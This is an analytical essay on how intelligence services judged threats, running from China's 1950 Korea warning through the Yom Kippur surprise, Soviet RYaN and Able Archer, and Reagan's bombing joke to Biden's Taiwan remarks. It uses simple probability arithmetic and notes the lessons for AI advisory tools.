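The most authoritative assessment was the CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950), which went to Truman on 12 October with the agreement of the State Department's and armed forces' intelligence organisations. It gives reasons for and against Chinese intervention. By intervening, China could gain prestige, avoid sharing a border with a pro-Western state and protect its supply of electricity from the Yalu River, which runs between China and Korea. But war with the United States could bring down the regime, Soviet air cover might not come, and the best time to intervene militarily had passed. Secretly helping North Korea would bring most of the benefits with less risk. The CIA found "no convincing indications" that China intended to intervene on a large scale, and judged such a step "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union decided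 on global war.

CIA historians who reviewed the agency's reporting traced the error mainly to that last condition (CIA, 1955). The estimators were confident that the Soviet Union did not want a world war and believed that a large Chinese intervention would start one, so they discounted Zhou's threats, the troop movements in Manchuria and their own list of reasons China might intervene. They had also written often about Chinese "volunteers", by which they meant minor reinforcements for the North Korean army. It apparently did not occur to them that China might send a whole army and call its soldiers volunteers, as it then did.

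The historians also point out that the 12 October estimate made later ones harder to change, because the CIA could hardly contradict an agreed statement without formally revising it. On 18 October the agency called open Chinese entry "less and less likely".

By then Chinese troops were already moving. On 15 October, MacArthur told Truman at Wake Island that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu and that UN forces would slaughter them. The US Army historian Erin Thompson, in *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)*, puts the force China deployed from mid-October at 260,000 to 300,000. The CIA knew of only 15,000 to 20,000 on 1 November. Late that month the Chinese launched a massive offensive, and within about a month they had driven the UN forces south of the 38th parallel.

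### Had Mao already decided?

Almost all Western scholars long agreed that China entered the war because American forces crossed the 38th parallel, and that it would have stayed out if they had stopped there. In the 1980s, newly released Chinese documents and memoirs led Chinese scholars to argue instead that Mao had decided a clash with the United States was inevitable months before the crossing, when Truman entered the war and sent the Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait.

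If the older view is right, heeding Zhou's warning would have prevented the war with China. If Mao was bound to fight anyway, heeding it could at most have delayed the clash or let the UN forces fight from better positions.

Mao's messages to the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, don't clearly support either view. The Wilson Center's *Ciphered Telegram No. 25199* (1950) is a reply from Mao that reached Moscow on 3 October, within hours of Zhou's meeting with Panikkar. In it Mao said that China had planned to send several divisions if the enemy advanced north of the parallel, but that he now feared sending them could have "extremely serious consequences". That week he also told a North Korean envoy that China could not send troops.

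Mao then changed course more than once. The Chinese leadership met on 4–5 October and agreed to send troops, and on 7 October Stalin pressed Mao to accept the risk of a wider war (The Moscow Times, *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War*). On 12 October the Soviet ambassador forwarded a message in which Mao said he had ordered a halt to the plan (Roshchin, 1950, *Ciphered Telegram No. 25553*). A day later Mao wrote that he and his colleagues had agreed to send the troops after all, even without Soviet air support (Mao, 1950, *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*).

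The CIA therefore called intervention improbable on the same day that Mao put it on hold. Its analysts had identified one of his worries, the lack of Soviet air cover. But their estimate covered the rest of the year, and Mao lifted the hold the next day.

These telegrams suggest that on 3 October even someone with access to Mao's correspondence could not have been sure what China would do. That weakens the popular version, in which China announced a firm decision and Washington refused to listen. Zhou's warning still showed that China had seriously considered intervening and that the American advance was the likely trigger, which was enough to make the risk substantial. It is less clear whether Johnson's compromise would have worked. In his telegram of 13 October, Mao wanted to begin by attacking South Korean troops, whom his army felt confident of beating, but by then American forces had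 crossed the parallel too.

### Sadat's deadlines

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since the 1967 war. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, Sadat raised the possibility of an agreement in 1971 if Israel gave up all the land it had captured. He also proclaimed 1971 the "year of decision" between war and peace. The year ended and "nothing had happened" (Kipnis, 2023). In 1972 Sadat vowed to push Israel back by the next birthday of the Prophet Muhammad, and that deadline passed too.

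Egypt also held large military exercises without attacking. In spring 1973, Israel saw signs of a coming attack and put its forces on a costly alert, but no attack came. The Washington Institute lists Israel's earlier mobilisations over false alarms and Sadat's repeated "years of decision" among the reasons Israel did not act in October. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser, considered Sadat a "buffoon" who could not resort to force.

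The missed deadlines that made Israeli analysts less worried also gave Sadat a stronger reason to fight. In Harkabi's *September 21, 1973*, Sadat knows that broken promises could bring a military revolt against him, and that a defeat could do the same. Each deadline that passed made another retreat more dangerous for him at home.

### "Low probability"

Israel's government set up the Agranat Commission (1974) to investigate why the attack had been a surprise. The commission mainly blamed two assumptions in military intelligence, which Israelis called "the conception": that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not start one without Egypt. It found that the conception had become obsolete by the time of the war, but that intelligence officers still used it to explain away what they saw.

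The assumption about air power made sense if Egypt wanted to defeat Israel, but Sadat had a smaller aim. The Egyptian brigadier general Abouseada (2000), in *The Crossing of the Suez Canal, October 6 1973*, describes the war as a way to break the "no-war, no-peace" stalemate. For that, Egypt needed only to cross the canal and hold some ground on the other side, where its anti-aircraft missiles could protect its troops.

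In the days before the war, Egyptian and Syrian forces massed along the front lines in unprecedented numbers. Israeli intelligence officers interpreted the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as another exercise. On 5 October they still rated the chance of war as "low" or "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning, the director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, warned that an attack would come at 18.00. It came at about 14.00, on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Prime Minister Golda Meir had ordered full mobilisation that morning, but there was no time to carry it out in an orderly way.

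Egypt kept its plans from its own army. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* describes commission records showing that at least 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know on 4 October that war was coming. Software that monitored their conversations would have found that many sincerely believed they were on an exercise.

Israeli analysts were less united than their reports suggested. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts responsible for Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely, but the political and military leaders who received the department's assessment did not know this. Disagreeing could also be risky, and Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that one intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack. The commission noted that only one body in the country produced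 such assessments, so the cabinet had no competing estimate that might have revealed the disagreement.

In testimony published by Ynetnews, the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, later said that "slim chances" meant "will not happen" in the army's terminology. He had thought the probability of war was low but the highest since 1967, and the word "low" did not convey that the risk had risen.

The commission nevertheless recommended ending Elazar's appointment. It held that he should have proposed calling up part of the reserves at the start of that week, and many more on 5 October, "even assuming that the enemy's intentions were still not clear". He had relied on Zeira's assurance that intelligence would give enough notice for an orderly call-up, but the commission found no basis for it. The commission was judging with hindsight, and the last costly alert had ended without a war. But the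 assurance was a separate mistake from the low estimate of the chance of war. Even if that estimate had been right, it would have been unwise to have no detailed plan for an attack without warning.

### The arithmetic of a bluff record

Israel reasonably took Sadat's threats less seriously after several had come to nothing. The rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose a leader carries out a fixed share of threats, and an analyst initially considers every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If the leader has made n threats and carried out s of them, the chance that the next one is real is (s + 1)/(n + 2). In effect, the rule adds one real and one empty threat to the record, so a short run of bluffs does not produce certainty.

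| Empty threats so far | Chance that the next one is real | Chance that at least one of the next four is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 1 in 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 1 in 8 | 36% |
| 18 | 1 in 20 | 17% |

An analyst in September 1973 might have counted three empty threats: the year of decision, the vow of 1972 and the scare of that spring. The rule then gives a 1 in 5 chance that the next one is real. Counting three exercises as well would bring the total to six and the chance down to 1 in 8. Neither figure is close to "will not happen". It would take 98 empty threats to bring the chance down to 1 in 100. After three bluffs, an analyst who plans to ignore the next four threats has an even chance of ignoring at least one real one.

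The results depend on the starting assumption that the first threat has a 50 percent chance of being real. If the analyst instead starts from the 8 percent base rate in the invented archive of threats to close a waterway, and gives it the same weight as two observations, the chance is about 3 percent after three empty threats and 2 percent after six. "Low probability" would fairly describe either figure.

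### When the record no longer applies

Both calculations assume that the leader's situation is the same for every threat. If the leader could not have carried out the earlier threats, they are weak evidence of what will happen once the leader can.

Suppose an analyst thinks a leader is equally likely to be a bluffer, who never acts on threats, or a determined leader, who carries out 60 percent of threats when the army is ready and none when it is not. The leader then makes six threats and carries out none.

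If the army was ready all along, a determined leader would have made six empty threats in a row only 0.4 percent of the time (0.4 to the sixth power). The leader is then almost certainly a bluffer, and the chance that the next threat is real is about a quarter of 1 percent. If the army was not ready, both kinds of leader would have produced the same record, so the analyst still can't tell which kind this one is. Once the army is ready, the chance that the next threat is real is half of 60 percent, or 30 percent. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred because they assume different things about what the leader could have done when making the six threats.

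Israeli intelligence should have recognized this problem from "the conception." If Egypt had held back because it lacked air power, its inaction was no evidence that Sadat lacked resolve. Israel should have watched for signs that Egypt had acquired the means to fight or had found a way to fight with less air power. Western reactions to Russian nuclear threats have also weakened with repetition, and language models can repeat Israel's mistake if they assume a speaker will act as before without checking what has changed.

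Zeira's officers could see some of what had changed in 1973, including how many troops were at the front and which way they faced. An ordinary exercise would be weak evidence of an attack, because Egypt had held exercises in years without a war. A deployment larger than any before it is stronger evidence. If such a deployment is ten times as likely before an attack as before an exercise (an invented figure), it raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 8 to 59 percent. The commission also criticised Zeira for not using additional means of collecting information that might have settled the question.

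Before China intervened, there were also signs of change that the Americans could see without trusting Zhou. American intelligence had reports that China was clearing civilians from areas along the Yalu, and in September the CIA counted about 400,000 Chinese troops near the Korean border or moving toward it. The Americans had also changed the situation themselves by going beyond their original aim of defending South Korea, and by October they were about to put an army on China's border.

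### Discounting the messenger, discounting the repetition

Officials in Washington who doubted Panikkar confused the question of whether Zhou had really made the threat with the question of whether China would carry it out. A messenger's bias is a reason for caution about whether a threat was made, but it isn't evidence about whether the threat will be carried out.

A warning from even a very unreliable messenger should not lower officials' estimate that a threat is real. Suppose they start with a 20 percent estimate that China will intervene. They think China would send such a warning 80 percent of the time if it was going to intervene and 20 percent of the time if it was not. A trustworthy report of the warning would raise their estimate to 50 percent. Now suppose the messenger is so biased that, when he has received no warning, he still reports one half the time. His report would still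 raise the estimate to 27 percent. Zhou's public speech and similar statements by the Chinese chief of staff made it much less likely than that that the messenger would have invented the warning.

The Israelis had no such doubts about the source, since Sadat made his threats himself and in public. They had to judge how much his past inaction revealed about his next move. Another messenger would not have helped them do this, though a second channel to Beijing could have helped Washington.

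Repetition also dulled the American response. On 10 October China declared again that its people could not "stand idly by". The American consul general in Hong Kong, Wilkinson (1950), reported that the statement had briefly stirred the gold market but did not seem to have changed the general opinion there that China would stay out. As the CIA later acknowledged, its analysts seem to have treated each occasion when China did not intervene, starting with the Inchon landing in September, as evidence that it never would.

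Zhou's warnings were harder to dismiss after China entered the war. In February 1951 the American diplomat Penfield (1951) reported that the British Foreign Office generally took Zhou's latest statements for propaganda, but was uneasy that "in this instance also" he might mean them. Penfield also mentioned signs that China might take a larger part in the fighting in Indochina. By the rule of succession, one threat carried out and none abandoned gives a 2 in 3 chance that the next will be carried out. China did not openly send its army into Indochina.

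## A Soviet warning computer and an American joke, 1981 to 1984

In 1950 and 1973, officials failed to prepare for attacks that their opponents had threatened. The Soviet Union had suffered a worse surprise in June 1941, when Nazi Germany invaded it. Forty years later, Soviet intelligence began a large programme to keep a nuclear attack from surprising the country in the same way. The programme, called RYaN from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", combined reports from officers abroad with a computer model. A CIA study (1997) found that memories of 1941 influenced it. RYaN is an early example of a government using a computer to help judge whether a rival would attack, and it was still under way when President Reagan joked about bombing Russia in 1984.

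### Why the programme grew in 1981

The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the White House. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, published it in 2015 after a 12-year fight for its release.

According to the board, the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, developed the computer model in the 1970s. It told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without one. The model became part of a wider warning effort after Reagan took office in January 1981 and announced a military build-up. That May the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told a conference of his officers that the new administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons.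 He made warning of such an attack the KGB's top priority. A secret speech by Andropov that the National Security Archive (2018) published from Ukrainian archives also mentions a "risk of the outbreak of war".

Soviet leaders also had practical reasons to worry about a surprise attack. Their bombers needed hours or days to get ready, and most of their missile submarines were usually in port. NATO planned to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, which the Soviets calculated would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missiles could not reach Moscow from the planned sites, but Soviet and allied sources credited them with a longer range.

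### Signs that officers had to report

The KGB told its offices abroad to look for NATO war plans, mobilisations and preparations for nuclear strikes. It also asked them to watch the flow of money and gold on Wall Street and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) gives more examples from East German files. Officers were to look for unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

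A government expecting nuclear war might do these things, but most of them also happen in peacetime. A car park may be full because a budget is due. The final list, which the Soviet Union and its allies settled only in 1986, had 292 indicators. If each had a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of appearing in a peacetime fortnight, about 15 would appear on average. A system that raised the alarm at ten indicators would then raise it most of the time. To set a better threshold, analysts would need to know how often each indicator appeared in peacetime and how often it appeared before a nuclear attack, but nobody had any record of the second.

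In February 1983 the KGB ordered its offices to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new. This was sensible in principle, because headquarters can learn from a report that a sign is absent, but it worked badly in London. None of the officers there who reported on RYaN believed that an attack was imminent, and two told their chief that Moscow was wrong. Yet the office kept sending alarming reports to satisfy the demand for them, and some of its officers felt that the office was partly to blame for Moscow's fears. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that offices had to pass on alarming information even if they doubted it.

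A report that an officer would send whether or not an attack was coming is no evidence of one. Headquarters would have learned more from the officers' doubts, but the officers left them out of their reports. As Miles recounts, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious. An AI advisory system that relied only on the reports would have reinforced this cycle. It would have given better advice if each officer had also been required to state how likely an attack was.

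### An index of 45

The computer model compared the overall power of the two countries. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a database of 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic strength, reportedly chosen from factors the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet economy. The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it.

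| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior, so the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The declassified text also contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans, or that the Politburo had ever made contingency plans based on its results. The board could not establish how much the model influenced the leaders.

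The index measured strength, and the KGB's analysts inferred intentions from it by assuming that an American government with decisive superiority might launch a surprise attack. On that assumption, the danger could grow even if no one in Washington was considering war. If American power grew by an eighth while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would fall from 45 to 40. A few years of poor Soviet harvests and rapid American growth could therefore push the index to the danger line. There was evidence against the assumption, since the United States did not attack between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power.

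More data would not have corrected this, because nothing in the 40,000 elements tested whether superiority leads to attack. The single number may have hidden the problem. A text from the period, quoted by the National Security Archive, describes the results of a computerised Soviet method as "highly objective, empirically provable". The board suspected that such a model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. Yarhi-Milo worries that AI can return leaders' assumptions to them with the authority of analysis, and that worry applies to this much simpler software too.

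### Did Able Archer frighten Soviet leaders?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, in an exercise called Able Archer 83, NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the change from conventional to nuclear war, following a script in which Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe. Relations between NATO and the Soviet Union were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to start deploying the Pershing II missiles.

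Soviet officers had good reason to watch such an exercise closely. Egypt had disguised its preparations for war as an exercise in 1973, and the Soviet Union had used exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Features of Able Archer also matched signs on the KGB's list, according to the National Security Archive.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the fear was real, at least for some Soviet leaders. During the exercise, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and the Soviet military took steps that Western intelligence had previously seen only in crises. Other changes had begun earlier. The army stopped helping with the harvest, missile submarines on duty cut the time they needed to launch from four hours to about 20 minutes, and a factory in Chelyabinsk switched from tractors to tanks. Measures like these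 were expensive for a struggling economy. A government that only wanted to frighten Western voters would have had little reason to speed up its submarines, which voters could not see. Soviet officials also described the danger in much the same terms in secret meetings as in public.

The most dramatic evidence came from Gordievsky, who recalled a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

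Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise was hiding an attack. He points out that most accounts of a near-war rely on Gordievsky, and that nobody has found the telegram. RYaN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Several senior officials distrusted the use of computers for this purpose. One noted that American systems had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks.

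Soviet allies also knew what NATO was doing. An East German military report described the script in advance and said that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war. A Soviet general staff officer later said that the Soviets monitored NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real launch order.

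The timing of the Soviet response is one of Miles's best arguments. The alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise's script reached the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders who suspected a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. The Politburo had met in emergency session after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. On 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system indicated a mass launch of American missiles, the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed it as a false alarm, and the general staff accepted his judgement at once. Commanders who expected an attack at any moment would probably have questioned him.

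Miles's evidence also has gaps. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and former officials may prefer to remember themselves as calm. The alert could also have ended because commanders were nervous for two days and then noticed that nothing was happening. The two sides describe RYaN differently too. In the board's account, the Politburo was receiving monthly reports from the model years before the date when Miles's documents show the programme leaving the research stage. Both could be right if the comparison of national strength was running while the analysis of agents' reports was unfinished, but the published documents do not settle this.

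There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared the United States was seeking the ability to strike first, but much weaker evidence that they mistook this exercise for the strike. Even Gordievsky, in words Miles quotes from a later book, called the exercise "not a cause of urgent concern". Andropov's own statements differ. In July 1981, two months after his warning to the KGB, he told the East German security chief that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them," he said. An advisory system with only one of these statements would have misjudged how certain he was.

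The dispute continued in 2021, when the State Department published more documents and several writers declared that the scare had been real. Miles answered them in War on the Rocks (2021). The National Security Archive says that the Soviets were both bluffing and afraid, which is quite possible, because a government can exaggerate a real fear.

### What American analysts did with the uncertainty

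In a December 1983 analysis cited by the National Security Archive, the CIA said that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a clash soon. The intelligence agencies went further in two formal estimates in 1984, saying they believed strongly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. If Miles is right, these estimates were broadly correct.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board objected to their certainty. The agencies knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions, yet they chose one explanation and explained away the facts that did not fit. The board wanted them to set out at least three possibilities:

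- Soviet leaders were using propaganda to slow the American build-up.
- Factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the threat for domestic reasons.
- The leaders really believed that the United States might be preparing to strike first.

Analysts would then rate separately how likely each possibility was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. In 1984 a reasonable analyst could have thought propaganda the most likely explanation. But dismissing real fear as propaganda was the most dangerous mistake, because further exercises might then have provoked a Soviet attack. This criticism applies even if Miles is right about what the leaders believed, since the analysts could not have known.

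Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, had already acted with this kind of caution. He saw the Soviet alert during Able Archer and advised against raising American readiness in response. The board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed.

### Reagan's microphone test

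On 11 August 1984 Reagan was at his ranch near Santa Barbara, California, preparing to give his weekly radio address. The speech began with the news that he had signed a law allowing student religious groups to meet in public high schools. During the sound check he parodied this opening, saying that he had signed legislation to "outlaw Russia forever" and adding, "We begin bombing in five minutes."

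The remark did not go out live. The Christian Science Monitor's *Off-the-record Reagan gibe at USSR lands on the record* (1984) reported that two networks had picked it up but not broadcast it. Under an agreement with the White House, anything the president said during sound checks was off the record. Rumours spread anyway, and within two days Gannett News Service had published the joke.

The first reports gave few details of the scene. An Associated Press story, printed in New Zealand's The Press as *'Off the record' remark recorded* (1984), said that no reporters had been present and that no copy of the tape was available. Two versions of the last line circulated, "We begin bombing in five minutes" and "The bombing begins in five minutes", and the White House would neither confirm nor deny either. Later retellings added details. HISTORY.com's *Reagan jokes about bombing Russia* describes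 a crowd of reporters laughing at the joke, but there was no such crowd if the Associated Press was right. An advisory system that found this version online might treat the laughter as evidence about the setting.

The Soviet government at first declined to comment. Within days its news agency and main newspapers denounced the remark as "unprecedentedly hostile" and as proof that Reagan was insincere about improving relations. Western diplomats thought the reaction exaggerated and suspected that Moscow wanted an advantage in negotiations. American officials assured the Soviet government that the remark did not reflect U.S. policy or military plans.

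The official Soviet complaint was mainly about Reagan's attitude. A joke can reveal what the speaker thinks of the target even if it is worthless as a forecast of an attack. This one revealed little new, because Reagan had already called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a prepared speech. It still terrified many Russians, according to WBEZ's *BBC Witness*.

### The message from Vladivostok

In October 1984 a Japanese newspaper, the Yomiuri Shimbun, reported a more alarming reaction, which the Christian Science Monitor summarised in *Japanese paper says Soviets issued brief war alert Aug. 15*. Four days after the joke, the Soviet Far Eastern Army had reportedly sent a coded signal from Vladivostok to a special unit nearby, saying it was entering a state of war with the United States, and had withdrawn it 30 minutes later. Listeners in Tokyo had reportedly intercepted the signal, and American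 forces in Japan and the Japanese authorities had gone on high alert.

Some evidence from the American side supports this. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reportedly told Representative Michael Barnes that the message came from "a wayward operator". Soviet ships in the North Pacific reportedly contacted Vladivostok in confusion, and the United States saw no preparations for an attack.

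Someone in Vladivostok probably sent a strange message, but the evidence that Soviet commanders ordered an alert is poor. The public record consists of a newspaper story published two months after the event and a second-hand account of what an agency told a congressman. It includes neither the intercept nor a Soviet document. If the agency's description was accurate, the message was one person's mistake or prank, not an order.

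The evidence that Reagan's joke caused the message is even weaker. It is mainly that the message came soon after the joke, and the Monitor's summary gets the joke's date wrong. By 15 August, the five minutes in the joke had been over for four days, so nobody could have taken it for a warning of an attack still to come. An operator might have been answering one joke with another, but that is a guess. A database that recorded the episode as "joke leads to Soviet nuclear alert" would treat a weak report as a precedent, and an AI system that learned from it would overestimate the danger of jokes.

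### What a transcript leaves out

People who knew the circumstances had several reasons to recognise a joke. Many of these disappear if a machine receives only the words.

| Cue | Why it pointed to a joke | In a transcript alone |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Reagan was testing a microphone before the real address | Missing, unless someone adds a note |
| Voice | Listeners could hear his tone | Missing |
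| Content | A law cannot outlaw a country, and presidents do not announce surprise bombing on the radio | Present |
| Parody | The sentence imitated the start of the real address | Clear only beside the text of that address |
| Habit | Reagan was known for anti-Soviet jokes | Missing, but other records contain it |
| Military activity | American forces made no matching preparations | Missing, and needs a separate source |
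| Deadline | Five minutes passed and nothing happened | Present if the transcript gives the time |

The absurd content is the main cue that survives, and it may be enough for a language model that is good at detecting irony, an ability researchers have measured. But a headline or database entry may keep only the last sentence, "We begin bombing in five minutes", which is not absurd by itself. It is short and specific and gives a deadline, so it looks like the clear ultimatums that leaders usually mean. A system should therefore try to find the whole passage and the occasion before it judges the wording.

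The lack of military activity is better evidence than anything in the wording, because the system can assess it without having to recognise a joke. A list like RYaN's could have been useful here. Ordinary life will always produce some of its 292 signs, so a few of them are weak evidence of an attack, but a bombing campaign with almost none of them would be very surprising. The absence of visible preparations is less reassuring if the threat is a missile strike, since some missiles can launch within minutes and an attacker would try to hide any other preparations.

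### "Just joking"

Reagan spoke during a sound check, under an existing rule that kept it off the record, so the White House did not need to invent an excuse for him. Other presidents' remarks have been called jokes only after people objected. Davies (2022), in *Interpretive challenges with American presidential discourse described as joking*, examined three examples involving Donald Trump. Americans in opposing political camps tended to hear either a harmless joke or a grave threat. In her view, a remark later described as a joke can have as many interpretations as it has audiences.

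A leader can therefore use a joke to test an idea, even if the leader finds the joke funny, and disown the idea if the reaction is bad, as the president in the strait example could. The joke can also work as a threat, because the people it concerns may change their behaviour before any denial, and may not believe the denial.

The excuse also makes bluffing more attractive. Suppose the president values the return of the trawlers at 10 and would lose 12 in support by backing down from a threat on national television. On average, the president gains from the threat only if the neighbour gives in more than 55 percent of the time. If the president can say "I was joking" and lose only 2, that threshold falls to 17 percent. A threat made with a smile is therefore weaker evidence of resolve than a plain one, since more bluffers would gain from making it. It is still some evidence that the idea is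 on the president's mind.

An advisory system can learn very little from a leader's later claim to have been joking, because a leader retreating from a serious statement would say the same thing. It can learn more from when the claim first appeared and what the leader does next. A leader who was joking has no reason to repeat the idea in a prepared speech, ask lawyers whether it is possible, or assign an official to pursue it.

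## American statements on defending Taiwan

The United States has for decades declined to settle in advance whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy usually called strategic ambiguity. American officials therefore have no plain answer for Beijing like the one they could truthfully give Moscow in 1984, that Reagan's joke about bombing Russia did not reflect any plan to do so. In 2021 and 2022 President Biden nevertheless said four times that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time officials added that American policy had not changed.

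### What the law requires

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23 million people. China claims it and refuses to rule out taking it by force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for American lawmakers, the United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan's government from 1955 but gave up the treaty when it switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979.

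The U.S. Congress passed the *Taiwan Relations Act* in 1979. Under the act, the United States "will make available" the arms that Taiwan needs to defend itself. Any attempt to decide the island's future by non-peaceful means, including a boycott or embargo, is "of grave concern". The United States must also "maintain the capacity" to resist force against Taiwan, but the act does not commit it to using that capacity. If a threat arises, the president must inform Congress, and the two then determine the response, which the act does not specify.

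American policy is equally careful about Taiwan's status. The Congressional Research Service's *China/Taiwan* explains that the policy concerns the process of settling the dispute, not any particular outcome. The United States usually says it "does not support" independence for Taiwan, which is weaker than opposing it.

### Deterring two governments at once

*The Taiwan Question* (Payne, 2021) describes how American governments have tried to avoid backing Taiwan so strongly that its leaders might declare independence, which could bring a Chinese attack, or so weakly that China might feel free to attack anyway. The hope that uncertainty will restrain both sides is called dual deterrence.

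Some invented figures show how uncertainty about American intervention could deter both China and Taiwan. Suppose China would gain 10 by taking Taiwan unopposed and lose 30 if the United States fought. An attack then has a positive expected value only if China puts the chance of American intervention below 25 percent. Suppose Taiwan would gain 5 from declaring independence under American protection and lose 45 if it had to fight alone. A declaration has a positive expected value only if Taiwan puts the chance above 90 percent. Any estimate between 25 and 90 percent therefore deters both. But if China came to value the island at 90 instead of 10, its threshold would rise to 75 percent, and doubt that used to deter it might no longer do so.

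Taiwan may need less restraining than the theory assumes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *While Pledging to Defend Taiwan from China, Biden Shifted on Taiwan Independence* (2022) cites a long-running survey in which only 5 percent of Taiwanese wanted independence as soon as possible. In another survey, 77 percent of American experts thought China would invade immediately if Taiwan declared independence.

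The formal model in *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* assumes that nobody can put odds on whether the United States would defend Taiwan, and that governments that dislike such uncertainty plan for the worst. China therefore holds back in case the United States fights, while Taiwan keeps paying for its own defence in case it doesn't. This works only if the United States is sufficiently stronger than China. As China catches up, the model predicts that the United States will make a firm commitment to keep Taiwan from siding with China. American statements in 2026 have, if anything, moved away from such a commitment.

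### Biden's four statements

Taipei Times' *US forces would defend Taiwan* describes Biden's two statements from 2021. Dawn's *In Tokyo, Biden says would be willing to use force* and New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) cover the two that followed.

| Occasion | What Biden said | What officials added |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News interview, August 2021 | Listed Taiwan among the countries that the United States has a commitment to defend | Policy had not changed |
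| CNN town hall, October 2021 | "Yes, we have a commitment to do that." | Policy had not changed |
| Press conference in Tokyo, May 2022 | "Yes", followed by "That's the commitment we made." | Policy had not changed |
| *60 Minutes* interview, September 2022 | "Yes, if in fact, there was an unprecedented attack." | He had said it before, and policy had not changed |

Biden himself sometimes joined in the clarification. CBS News (2022) reported that after the Tokyo press conference he too insisted that policy had not changed. Kishida had said twice before Biden's "Yes" that both countries' positions on Taiwan were unchanged, according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan* (2022). Accurate summaries of the event could therefore leave opposite impressions, depending on which man they quoted.

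Even the condition in the fourth statement changed in retelling. Biden said "unprecedented", but the Council on Foreign Relations paraphrased him as promising help against an "unprovoked" attack. Biden may well have meant that, but "unprovoked", unlike "unprecedented", excludes an attack that follows a declaration of independence. An AI advisory system working from the paraphrase would find a limit on the promise that Biden never stated.

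### A slip, a new policy or a deliberate mixture

The best evidence that Biden misspoke is that the commitment he described does not exist in law. *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* (2020), from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes a 2001 newspaper article in which Biden, then a senator, wrote that the United States had no obligation to defend Taiwan. He therefore probably knew the legal position, but he could still have worded his remarks carelessly twenty years later.

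Repetition also makes a slip less likely. Suppose a president whose aides have corrected a slip repeats it at the next opportunity one time in five, while a president who means the statement repeats it four times in five. Three repetitions then favour the second explanation by 64 to 1. The figures are invented, and the real ratio would be lower because one lasting misunderstanding could produce all four statements. But the questions were hard to mishear. World Politics Review's *Biden’s Taiwan ‘Gaffe’ Just Said the Quiet Part Out Loud* recounts that the reporter in Tokyo contrasted sending weapons to Ukraine with getting involved militarily, and asked whether Biden was willing to do the latter to defend Taiwan. Corey Wallace, an expert on Japanese politics quoted in LAist's *Biden Says The US Would Be Willing To Intervene Military*, thought American allies were unlikely to see the answer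 as a gaffe.

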